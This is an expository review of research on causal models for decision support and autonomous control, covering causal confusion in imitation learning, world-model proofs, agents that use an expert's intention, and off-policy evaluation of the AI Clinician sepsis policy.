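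*Causal Learning for Fault and Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Rawal, 2026) argues that causal graphs can give drone operators insights that correlation-based methods cannot. The evidence comes from one flight with a controlled engine failure. Rawal used a discovery algorithm and knowledge of flight to draw a graph from the flight data, running from throttle through thrust, airspeed, lift and altitude to engine failure. The last arrow looks backwards, because an aircraft normally loses height when its engine fails. An operator who trusted it might watch the altitude for early signs of engine trouble. Some of the other arrows were almost bound to appear, such as the one from airspeed to lift, because lift was not measured and Rawal calculated it from airspeed and pitch. Rawal presents the graph as a plausible explanation, not established fact, but did not run a correlational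 method on the same flight or test whether the graph helped anyone.

### The Torino adviser

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin built the AI adviser for the simulated formaldehyde plant around a dynamic influence diagram. They also used reinforcement learning to train a controller for each kind of fault, which proposed exact settings. If a proposed setting fell outside the diagram's recommended range, the screen showed only the range.

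Like Mietkiewicz and colleagues, Abbas and colleagues compared people who had the adviser with people who had only the on-screen procedures. They studied 47 graduate students, about half in each group. They recorded what the students did, gave them questionnaires, tracked their eyes, and used a smartwatch to measure their pulse and skin conductance.

Again, participants with the adviser recovered faster but were less aware of the state of the plant. The abstract says that awareness increased, but the detailed results and the discussion say that it fell. The two papers probably share many participants, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Participants with the adviser also set off fewer alarms and kept closer to the actions in the operating manual, but plant outcomes, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. In the alarm flood, those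 with the adviser became less accurate and reported a higher workload.

The eye-tracking showed that some people read only the adviser's suggestions, some also followed its exact settings, and some ignored it and worked from the full procedures. Abbas and colleagues noticed that people who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, though the researchers examined only six people in detail.

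They also tried to predict which participants would fail. They used a *hidden Markov model*, which infers a series of hidden states from a series of observations, and fitted one with three states to the records of plant readings, alarms and mouse clicks. One state appeared only in participants who failed the alarm flood, often well before the failure, and the paper reports an accuracy of 95.8%. A future adviser could use such a warning to offer to take over. However, the model was not running during the experiment, and the researchers identified the failure state by checking who had failed, so the method still needs to be tested on new people.

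The experiment can't show whether the causal model sped up recovery. The adviser's panel gave people an earlier warning, a named cause, a shorter list of steps, an exact setting and a box that blinked when the advice changed. Any one of these might explain the faster recovery, and the blinking box doesn't need a causal model, since an ordinary fault detector could trigger it. To isolate the effect of the named cause, the researchers would have needed another group using the same panel with the cause removed. In *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, 46 people used either paper or a screen, and those with paper had slightly better awareness, so the medium may matter too.

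We can learn little from this evidence about experienced operators. Abbas and colleagues describe their participants as non-experts. The full experiment included some staff who knew the process, but Amazu and colleagues report an average age of 25.

### When causal information makes choices worse

Psychologists have tested causal information more directly, by giving some people a diagram and others nothing. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments with American adults recruited online. In the first, 1,718 people advised a student who wanted to avoid gaining weight at college. The correct answer was to maintain a healthy diet. Of those given no extra information, 88.8% chose it, compared with 82.7% of those given a short text about the causes of weight gain and 80.1% of those given a diagram of the same causes.

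The wrong answers suggest that the diagram misled people because they found a real cause in it and settled for that. More of the people who saw the diagram recommended a half-hour walk every weekend or avoiding friends. The diagram linked both exercise and social life to weight, but the walk was less exercise than the diagram called for, and social life affected weight only indirectly.

In the second experiment, participants answered a question about how a man with type 2 diabetes could control his blood sugar. Among people without the disease, a diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6%. Among the 23 people who had it, the share fell from 61.5% to 50%, but the group was so small that the fall could easily be chance. The third experiment reproduced the main results with new participants, who also reported how confident they were. With the diagram, the share who were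 very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question. On the diabetes question, it rose from 41.7% to 68.8% among people without the disease.

In the fourth experiment, 92% of participants given a diagram of an imaginary factory correctly worked out which switches would make its conveyor belt run fastest. On a question about retirement savings, however, causal information lowered the share of correct answers from 70.3% to 58%, whether or not people had investing experience. On a new diabetes question, a diagram made no significant difference to people without the disease (68.9% answered correctly without the diagram and 74.7% with it). The harm on familiar topics is therefore better established than the benefit on unfamiliar ones.

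In a later study, *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people four questions about health and money and had them explain their choices. They answered 61.6% correctly with no information, 53.5% with causal text and 50.1% with a diagram. Many brought in considerations of their own. One thought a healthy diet was the hardest thing to keep up, while another called it one of the easier options. People who drew on their prior knowledge or experience tended to do well without a diagram, but this advantage disappeared when they had one. Among people who saw a diagram, those who relied on it entirely did best. These are correlations from an exploratory study, but they fit the idea that people struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe.

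These results are a reason for caution, because an experienced operator has many beliefs about her compressor. But the results are only weak evidence about her, because none of the experiments tested trained operators. The participants were members of the public answering a few multiple-choice questions, and having diabetes or a pension is not equivalent to an operator's training.

### How much of the diagram to show

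Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, suspected that the earlier diagrams had contained too much. They wrote questions on 12 familiar topics, such as saving money and buying a house, and drew a 12-node diagram for each. They then made a simple version that kept only the path leading to the best answer. One group of 400 people, divided among four conditions, gave these results:

| Diagram | Correct answers |
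|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Simple | 74.6% |
| Simple, plus two more nodes | 63.3% |
| Full | 58.6% |

Only the simple diagram clearly helped. Adding two accurate but unnecessary nodes reduced the benefit, and results were no longer significantly better than with no diagram.

In another experiment, 800 people chose how much information they wanted before each question. They asked for the full diagram only 14% of the time and for none 21% of the time. Those who chose the simple diagram did best, with 80.2% correct. People who were more confident were slightly less accurate, so an operator who feels she doesn't need the diagram may be wrong.

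Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg, in *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, found a gentler decline. They showed 598 people diagrams with 2 to 11 nodes, and accuracy fell from 76% with the smallest to 70% with the largest. In a second experiment, diagrams with a feedback loop led to better choices than diagrams of the same size without one (74% against 69%), perhaps because the loop drew attention to the goal. They also reviewed 234 papers on causal discovery methods from five leading AI conferences. Most evaluated a method by how accurately it recovered the true diagram, and none tested whether a person could use the result. Under that measure of accuracy, an algorithm that finds 11 correct nodes scores higher than one that finds 2, even if the smaller diagram would help an operator more.

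### Causal content or a clearer display

One of Kleinberg and Marsh's experiments nearly separates the effect of causal content from the effect of how it is displayed. They gave two groups the same full diagrams, but coloured the relevant path orange for one group. The group with the coloured path answered 81.1% of questions correctly, compared with 65.1% for the group with plain diagrams and 65.8% for people with no diagram. Since the plain diagrams made no measurable difference, the whole improvement came from highlighting the relevant path.

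The orange path was also a strong hint, because the researchers had coloured the path to the answer they considered correct. A plain recommendation might have worked just as well. Another of their questions shows how strongly a diagram can influence people even when no answer is clearly correct. A man who wanted to lose weight could add vegetables to his recipes or skip the food adverts on television. Only 1% of people chose skipping the adverts without a diagram, compared with 44% of those who saw a simple diagram in which adverts affected diet and diet affected weight.

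Most of the benefit measured in these experiments therefore seems to come from directing attention. But the software needs the causal model to determine where to direct it, even if the operator never sees the model. A clearer display of the compressor's 4.8% would only lead more people to leave the load alone. Once the software has calculated the 30% and the 2%, the screen could show both figures, along with the most likely cause and the one finding that would change the advice. For the freezing night, the advice would be to cut the load unless the sensor is loose.

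No one yet knows whether such a screen would help an operator catch the machine's mistakes. The psychologists designed their diagrams to lead people to the right answer, and Abbas and colleagues treated their adviser's settings as the best available. To find out, researchers could give trained operators some wrong recommendations and show the cause to only half of the operators, keeping the screens otherwise identical.

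## Putting a causal model inside an autonomous controller

An autonomous controller has no operator who needs a clearer display, so a causal model can help it only by changing which actions it chooses. Such a model should prevent one failure of imitation learning. A program trained to copy an expert may choose the right actions by relying on the wrong cues, and nobody will notice until it acts by itself.

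### Braking because the brake light is on

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two programs that learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both programs predict the driver's recorded actions well, but on a real road the one that sees more drives worse. It has learned to brake when the brake light is on. Since the light comes on only after braking, the program does not start braking for a pedestrian.

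This is *causal confusion*, in which the program treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. The light predicts braking in the recordings because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) traces both the braking and the light to the hazard on the road, because the driver brakes for the hazard and braking turns on the light. Once the program is driving, its own earlier actions control the light, so it can't use the light to detect the hazard.

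A plant that logs its compressor's load every 15 minutes could make the same mistake. Suppose that over 1,000 readings the operators cut the load ten times and restore it each time. A controller that always repeats the last setting will match the operators' setting 980 times, an accuracy of 98%. But if it runs the compressor by itself, it will never change the load.

Causal confusion can make a controller fail even in situations the expert handled every day, whereas compounding error, the other weakness of imitation, leads it into situations the expert never met. Testing the controller on recordings held back from training doesn't reveal causal confusion, because the misleading cue predicts the expert's actions in those recordings too.

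de Haan and colleagues demonstrated this by adding the previous action to the inputs of several simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, for example, a small number on the screen showed the last move. The program that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better than one that did not, but it scored lower when it played. They also cite an experiment on driving in the video game GTA V. A model that received the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than one without it. When the two models drove, the one with the past path covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the results varied widely.

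### Finding the cause by intervening

With *n* inputs, the expert might have been using any of 2ⁿ sets of them, or 1,024 sets for ten inputs. de Haan and colleagues trained one network to imitate the expert under all of these sets, by blanking out a random selection of inputs each time and marking for the network which ones were missing. This gave them a policy for every set, and they looked for the right one in two ways.

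One was to run policies that used different inputs and compare their total scores. The other was to find the situations in which the policies disagreed most and ask the expert what to do. In the driving example, a policy that relies on the light and one that relies on the road disagree whenever a pedestrian steps out while the light is off. Asking the driver what to do then can show which policy is right, even when hours of ordinary recordings might not.

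On two simple control tasks, running the policies identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. A rival imitation method needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on one of them. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On the Atari games, running the policies helped but asking the expert did not.

The method also needs inputs that separate causes from distractions. A camera image mixes them, so the researchers first compressed each image into a few dozen distinct factors. They tested the method only on simple, artificial tasks. In a plant, some of the candidate policies would ignore vibration, and engineers could safely try those only in a simulator.

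### Causal confusion in current driving models

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a published driving model, SparseDrive, relies on road users that should not matter. They deleted each detected road user from the model's internal description of the scene and recorded how far the planned path moved. They then judged each road user's relevance using a physical rule based mainly on whether it was in or entering the car's path and how soon the two might collide.

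On average, relevant road users moved the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. But the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame moved it about as much as an average relevant one. This makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it compares the largest of several dozen influences with an average. It is more worrying for anyone testing such models that the usual error score barely reflected the problem. That score, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, changed by less than 10 centimetres when the researchers removed the suspect road users.

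In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent causal confusion by building the adjustment formula into a driving model. The formula averages over the values of a confounder, but driving records do not list every feature of a scene that makes, say, junctions and braking occur together. The researchers therefore clustered an existing model's internal representations of objects, roads and traffic and used the clusters as stand-ins for the confounder.

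On recorded drives, the share of plans that led to a collision fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. Measured by absolute error, the new model also depended less on the car's own speed, a cue much like the brake light. When the researchers set the speed reading to zero, its average error rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres, while the original model's rose from 0.74 to 6.94, though both errors grew about ninefold. In a simulator where the car's actions affected what happened next, the new model succeeded on 19.4% of routes, up from 14.2%. Another model, which the researchers describe as optimised for such tests, succeeded on 48.6%. The adjustment seems to have helped, but it can remove only the confounding that the clusters capture.

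Other researchers have changed what the model learns from. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, attribute causal confusion partly to the demonstrations, because a human driver's path includes habits and small errors that nothing in the scene explains. They trained a model to follow the centre of the lane and avoid the predicted paths of other vehicles, and used the human path mainly where no lane centre was close enough. The model also succeeded on 48.6% of routes in that simulator. *CausalDrive* (2026) likewise separates where a driver meant to go from how they drove there.

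The expert can also act for a good reason that the learner cannot see. In driving simulators the expert is often a program that has the exact position of everything, including a pedestrian hidden behind a van. When it brakes for the pedestrian, a learner with ordinary sensors sees braking with no visible cause. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) limited the expert to roughly what the learner could sense and made it more cautious in the dark and in heavy rain. The expert drove as well as before. The learner's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones. The method did not add a causal model to the controller.

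Learning from operators' corrections can cause another problem. Suppose a controller proposes opening a valve to 70% and the operator sets it to 60%. Engineers could leave the controller unchanged and train a small add-on to supply the correction, here −10 percentage points. If the add-on also receives the proposed 70% as an input, it can learn to output its own estimate of the operator's setting minus the proposal. Adding that output to the proposal cancels the proposal out, so the add-on alone determines the final setting.

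Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, prove that training such an add-on is equivalent to training a new imitator from scratch, however many corrections the operator makes. To fix this, they withhold the proposal from the add-on. With two hours of human corrections, a real robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10% to 53.3%. They call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", noting that each earlier form needed its own fix.

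### Planning with the effects of actions

An imitator has to work out why the expert acted. A planner doesn't, because it has a model of what its own actions do. It predicts the result of each action it could take, carries out the one with the best expected outcome, then reads the sensors and plans again. Google's data-centre controller works roughly this way.

A causal model would keep a compressor controller from treating the drop in vibration after a load cut as a sign of recovery. Suppose a worn bearing vibrates at 8 millimetres a second at full load and 4 after a cut, while a sound one vibrates at 3 and 1.5. A controller that only checks whether vibration is below 6 will restore full load when the reading falls to 4. A planner that models the effect of the cut will keep the load down, because a sound bearing would read 1.5 at the reduced load.

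A planner can also compare actions over several shifts. Suppose reducing the load costs 7 per shift, including the remaining risk of failure, while replacing the bearing costs 15 and ends the problem. A controller that plans for one shift will reduce the load, but over three shifts that would cost 21, so a controller that plans for three will replace the bearing.

*Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) combined imitation with planning at decision time and found the combination much more robust to distracting inputs than the other imitation methods it tested. But good planning depends on an accurate model. Because a planner searches for the action with the best predicted result, it is likely to pick actions whose benefits the model overestimates.

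A controller can improve a causal model by running experiments, which someone reading old records cannot do. If oil temperature and vibration always rise together, the records may be consistent with either one causing the other. A controller can turn on an oil cooler and measure whether the vibration falls. Its decisions are also better recorded than the operators' were, because engineers can log every input it used. When an operator cut the load because she heard grinding, nobody wrote down the reason.

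These advantages depend on the controller sometimes taking different actions in the same conditions. If it always cuts the load at high vibration and never at low, its records, like the operators', won't show what happens when it does the opposite. Trying both actions on real equipment can mean sometimes taking the worse one. A simulator avoids that harm, but the controller can't learn from it about anything the simulator's builders left out.

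### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that a decision-maker that copes with a large enough set of changes in its conditions must have learned an approximate causal model. So if an engineer trained a controller under so many conditions that it coped with any change, the controller would have learned such a model even if the engineer never built one in.

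The measure of performance is regret, here the average shortfall from the best policy's result. The changes are *local interventions*, which set a variable to a fixed value or transform it by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as adding 10 degrees to the temperature. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one change happens with probability *m* and another with probability 1 − *m*. It knows which change or mixture applies but cannot retrain.

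The proof depends on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent decides whether to order a spare bearing. Ordering costs 5, and the plant loses 100 if the bearing is worn and there is no spare, so the best policy is to order when the chance of wear is above 5%.

An investigator who sees only the agent's orders can work out whether hot oil causes wear. She tells the agent that, with probability *m*, someone has kept the oil cold, and that otherwise someone has just fitted a new bearing, which cannot be worn. If a bearing in cold oil is worn with probability *q*, the overall chance of wear is *mq*. She raises *m* until the agent starts to order, at *m* = 0.25. At that point *mq* is 5%, so *q* is 20%. She repeats this with hot oil, and the agent switches at *m* = 0.125, so *q* is 40%. The agent's choices therefore imply that heat causes wear. If heat were only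 a symptom of wear, forcing the oil to be hot or cold would not change the chance of wear, and the agent would switch at the same *m* both times.

The investigator's estimates are less precise when the agent is imperfect. With a regret of up to 1, the agent might switch anywhere from *m* = 0.2 to 0.3 for cold oil, so her estimate of *q* could be anywhere from 17% to 25%. For hot oil, it could be from 33% to 50%. She would still find the link, but she might miss one that raised the chance of wear only from 20% to 22%.

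Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the choices of an agent with no regret determine every causal link and probability among the variables that influence the outcome. If the agent has a small regret, errors in the model recovered from its choices grow in proportion to that regret, and the model may lack weak links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well after any such change.

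Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need to have learned the same. It also follows that if a plant's records cannot show whether heat causes wear or wear causes heat, no training method can turn those records alone into a controller that handles every such change.

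The proof covers only decisions that do not affect the variables that determine the outcome. It applies to ordering a spare bearing, which doesn't affect how the bearing wears, but not to cutting the load, which does. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions like cutting the load. The proof also assumes that the agent can handle changes to every relevant variable, which is far more than any engineer could test. An agent that handles only a few of these changes may have learned only part of the causal model.

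### New goals and new conditions

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow the agent's actions to affect its surroundings, but ask it to handle new goals instead of new conditions. The agent sees the complete state of its surroundings, which follow fixed rules, and pursues goals made of up to *n* steps. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is a failure rate. They prove that its policy determines a *world model*, meaning the probability *P* of each next state given the present state and the action. The error in *P* is at most

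√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If the true probability is 30% and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 22 percentage points for goals of 11 steps and 7 points for goals of 101 steps.

The proof again derives the probabilities from the agent's choices. The investigator offers a goal that the agent can reach in either of two ways, and its choice reveals which is more likely to succeed. For example, one way might require a certain result at most three times in ten attempts, and the other more than three times. In a small simulation with 20 states, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agent failed completely at some goals. However, an agent whose goals extend only to its next step can be optimal without containing such a model, so its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

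Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that adapting to new conditions requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a controller can predict the compressor's temperature and vibration after every load setting. It can plan for any new target, such as running quietly at night or staying cool in summer, without information about whether heat causes the vibration or the vibration causes heat. If engineers then fit an oil cooler, the controller needs that information, because the cooler will reduce the vibration only if heat was causing it.

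Ordinary training might produce the required causal knowledge, and the proofs apply however the agent acquired it, so neither result means that engineers must build an explicit causal model into a controller. Richens and colleagues still see their result as a reason to build world models into agents, since a capable agent can't avoid learning one. But they stress that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

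Neither paper shows that any deployed system meets its conditions. The controller at the Yokkaichi plant has run one distillation column for years, within fixed limits. It could do this by learning what works in that column, so its good record is no evidence that it could predict the effect of replacing the column's heat source.

### An agent that reads the physician's intention

An agent can know exactly how the world works and still choose badly if it cannot see relevant facts about the case. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates this problem from causal confusion, in which the misleading cue is visible. Nguyen and colleagues dealt with the missing facts by hiding them from the expert too. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) kept the expert's extra knowledge and looked for a way to use it.

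In their simulated example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The result depends on the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and wealth. The physician sees all three. The agent knows how every factor affects the result, but for privacy reasons it sees only the corticosteroid level. For patients with a low level, the chances of being healthy after the visit are:

| Patient's mood and wealth | Without the drug | With the drug | Physician's choice |
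|---|---|---|---|
| Good mood, wealthy | 20% | 90% | No drug |
| Good mood, poor | 90% | 20% | Drug |
| Low mood, wealthy | 80% | 30% | Drug |
| Low mood, poor | 30% | 80% | No drug |

The four kinds of patient are equally common, so 55% end up healthy whether everyone gets the drug or no one does. The agent can't do better than choosing at random, however much medical knowledge it has. Only 25% of the physician's patients end up healthy, because she makes the wrong choice for every kind of patient.

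Her choices still give information about the patient. When she intends to give the drug, the patient must be of the second or third kind, and withholding it leaves 85% healthy. When she intends to withhold it, giving it also leaves 85% healthy. An agent that asks what she intends and then does the opposite therefore does better than both the physician and the agent working alone. The same is true at high corticosteroid levels, where the figures are 15% for the physician, 45% for the agent alone and 75% for the agent that asks what she intends.

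Over a long series of simulated visits, in which treatment also affected the next corticosteroid level, the total rewards were:

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 4,649 |
| Random choice | 12,147 |
| Agent alone | 12,162 |
| Agent that reads the physician's intention | 19,650 |

Zhang and Bareinboim call the last policy a *counterfactual agent*. It compares actions by E[*Yₓ* | *s*, *x*′], the average result of action *x* among patients with corticosteroid level *s* for whom the physician intended *x*′. When *x* differs from *x*′, this average is counterfactual because it describes what would happen if these patients received something other than what she intended.

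Deferral, which sends each case to whoever is more likely to be right, would not produce this policy. The agent does better than this physician at both corticosteroid levels, so deferral would never send her a case and would lose the information in her choices.

The agent must learn how the physician's intentions relate to results. It can ask her which treatment she would choose and then sometimes assign one at random, so that it observes the results of both treatments for each intention. In the simulation, this took about 25 rounds of learning, or 2 when the agent started with 5,000 past cases. In a hospital, it would mean sometimes overruling doctors at random, which would need the same justification as any clinical trial.

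### When the advice can be dropped

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy that uses the physician's intention is never worse than the best policy that does not, since the agent can always ignore her intention. They also prove that the agent can ignore it without doing worse if the physician's decision depends only on things the agent observes. In the diagram, this means no arrow runs from a hidden factor to her decision.

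The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the physician's advice also adds nothing if the hidden facts that influence her don't affect how patients respond. Her accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the agent needs her. Once the agent has a correct model, it can do without an excellent physician who uses only the corticosteroid level, but it still needs the terrible physician in the example.

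Since asking takes a person's time, Zhang and Bareinboim also worked out the best policy when the agent may use the advice in only a limited share of visits. The total reward was 13,023 with a limit of 10%, 15,580 with 50% and 18,736 with 90%. The improvement was roughly proportional to the share, probably because advice in this example adds 30 percentage points at either corticosteroid level, so there is no reason to save it for particular cases. In a plant, an operator's advice is likely to matter more on some nights than others.

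The gain also depends on the person continuing to form her own judgment. If the compressor's operator sees the controller's recommendation first and repeats it, her stated intention depends only on what the controller already knows, so by the theorem it can't improve the controller's decisions. The same happens if she stops walking over to the machine because the controller decides anyway. A physician who noticed that the agent always did the opposite of what she said would probably change her answers, and the agent would have to relearn what they mean. It would also be simpler to show her the results and let her correct her own mistakes. Because real experts are seldom so consistently wrong, the gain may be much smaller in practice.

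A better sensor may replace the operator's advice. If her only extra information is the grinding she hears, a microphone could supply it at all hours. Before it stops consulting her, the plant could install the microphone and keep recording her intended action for several months to check whether she notices anything else. If her intention still helped to predict failure among machines with the same sensor readings and the same load, she would be noticing something that the sensors miss.

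## Measuring whether a decision system improves outcomes

Engineers can score a prediction against old records because the records contain the outcome, but they cannot score a decision this way. If an operator cut the load on a machine that a new controller would have left at full load, the records show only what happened after the cut. A policy of leaving every shaking compressor alone has no recorded outcome in 900 of the 1,000 episodes.

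Counting how often the controller agrees with the operators does not show whether it would improve outcomes. A plant that wants to improve on its operators needs to know which choice was better when the two disagreed, but it has no outcomes for the controller's choices in those cases.

### Reweighting old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under an old one. A large family of methods, called importance sampling, keeps the cases in which people happened to do what the new policy would have done, and counts each of them more heavily to stand in for the rest. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write the basic estimate as

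*V* = (1/*N*) Σ *w*ₙ*R*ₙ,

where *N* is the number of cases, *R*ₙ the result of case *n* and *w*ₙ its weight. The weight is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy took it.

One policy to evaluate is "never cut the load at high vibration". Operators left 100 of the 1,000 shaking machines at full load, a probability of 10%, so each of those 100 has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. The other 900 have a weight of zero. Thirty of the 100 machines failed, so the estimated failure rate is 30 × 10/1,000, or 30%. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the estimate, is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to reject the policy.

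In this example, the weights only reproduce the failure rate among the 100 machines. They change the estimate when the old policy treated groups differently. For a policy of never cutting the load on any machine, each of the 100 shaking machines counts ten times and each of the 1,000 quiet ones counts once. The estimated failure rate is (300 + 60)/2,000, or 18%, the same as the adjustment formula gave.

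If operators had left only 10 shaking machines alone and 3 of them had failed, each of the 10 would count 100 times. The estimate would still be 30%, but its standard error would be 14.5 points, and a fourth failure would have raised it to 40%. The method cannot evaluate cutting the load at low vibration, because there are no such cases to reweight.

Small changes to the old policy are easier to evaluate. If the new policy left 20% of shaking machines at full load instead of 10%, the weights would be 2 and 0.89, and the estimate would use all 1,000 episodes. The estimated failure rate would be 7.6%, with a standard error of about 1 point.

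These weights are correct only if the engineers know what the operators were reacting to. Suppose half of the 1,000 shaking machines were also grinding, and nobody recorded it. Operators heard the grinding and left only 20 of those 500 machines alone, of which 14 failed. They left 80 of the other 500 alone, of which 16 failed. The correct weights are 500/20 = 25 and 500/80 = 6.25, so the failure rate under the new policy would be (14 × 25 + 16 × 6.25)/1,000, or 45%. Engineers who have no record of the grinding will give all 100 machines a weight of 10 and get 30%. Their standard error will still be about 4.6 percentage points because it reflects only random variation, and more records would shrink it without correcting the estimate. Randomising the decisions avoids this problem. In the student-aid trial, reminders were assigned at random, so the researchers knew the right weights.

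Medical treatment adds another difficulty because it is a series of decisions. The weights for each decision multiply, so if a policy recommends a single action at each step, the evaluation can use only the patients whose doctors took the recommended action every time. If the policy and the doctors had an independent 80% chance of agreeing at each of 13 steps, they would agree at every step for only about 5% of patients.

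### The AI Clinician

The best-known test of these methods concerns sepsis. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels, but disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018 a team led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of both every four hours. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on intensive-care records, with a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died.

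The team estimated the value of the AI's policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' actual treatment at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100, from the records of 79,073 admissions not used in training. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses the AI recommended. On average, the AI recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors gave.

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's creators, had already shown how weak both kinds of evidence could be. They trained a similar policy on 19,275 sepsis patients from one of the same databases. Of the 3,855 patients held back for testing, an average of only 25 had been treated as the policy recommended throughout, so only they counted in the estimate of its performance. These patients were also atypical, staying for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients.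 Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

With one standard estimator, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors, so a hospital that trusted the estimate would have withheld both from people in septic shock. The policy appeared best because the only patients whose treatment matched it were less ill to begin with.

Comparing doses was no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the difference was zero, but this is weak evidence for the policy, because a policy of never treating anyone produced the same U-shaped curve. For that policy the difference is simply the dose, and sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Random recommendations also produced the curve, largely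 because most possible doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) made a similar criticism of the AI Clinician itself. They found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors, and argued that the AI's high score had the same origin. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the no-drug score came from the healthiest patients, but replied that the AI could not have benefited in the same way because it gave more vasopressor than the doctors did.

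That reply answers the charge that the AI had learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't show that the matching patients were typical. During a long illness, doctors have more chances to depart from the policy's recommendations, so the method tends to drop patients with long stays whatever the policy recommends. Komorowski and colleagues restricted the AI to treatments that doctors had used fairly often. In 513 of its 750 patient categories, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended dose. But a choice that 5% of doctors made has a weight of 20, and two such choices in a row have a weight of 400.

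The reported simulation of patients under the doctors' treatment predicted a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. The prediction was accurate, but this comparison tests the model only under the old policy. The model could still be wrong about what happens when doses change.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoids off-policy evaluation of sepsis treatment, partly because nobody knows how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. Analysts have to estimate these probabilities, so the weights contain errors too. Gottesman and colleagues are less pessimistic and recommend checking how many patients have non-negligible weights, keeping the learned policy close to what doctors already do, and asking clinicians whether the records include everything that guided treatment.

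### From records to patients

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready to control drug doses and needed prospective testing. The first step was *shadow mode*, in which a system processes current patients' data but the staff treating them do not see its output. The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes plans to run the system this way at two NHS trusts, then show its recommendations to clinicians to find out whether the recommendations were acceptable and technically feasible. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the investigators presented batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors to check the algorithm's safety, and planned a second study with the system running in real time.

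Shadow mode can reveal software faults and recommendations that alarm doctors, but not whether the system would help patients live longer, because patients still receive the treatment their doctors choose. The second study was observational and planned for 64 participants, too few to detect a realistic change in survival. Its registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists its status as unknown.

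Trials of simpler strategies provide some indirect evidence. *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026) summarises randomised trials in sepsis as finding no difference in outcomes between giving more fluid and giving less. These trials did not test the AI Clinician, which varies the dose from patient to patient, but they suggest that its tendency to recommend less fluid would not save many lives if doctors applied it to everyone.

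A later learned policy, OVISS, recommends when to add vasopressin, a second-line drug for raising blood pressure. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that developers trained OVISS on more than 3,500 patients and tested it on nearly 11,000 others. Patients whose care matched its recommendations were less likely to die in hospital. The U-shaped curves showed why such a difference needs careful adjustment for how ill the patients were. In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* reported that using vasopressin earlier does not reduce mortality in septic shock. An individualized rule could still help some patients, but showing this would require a trial comparing the rule with ordinary care.

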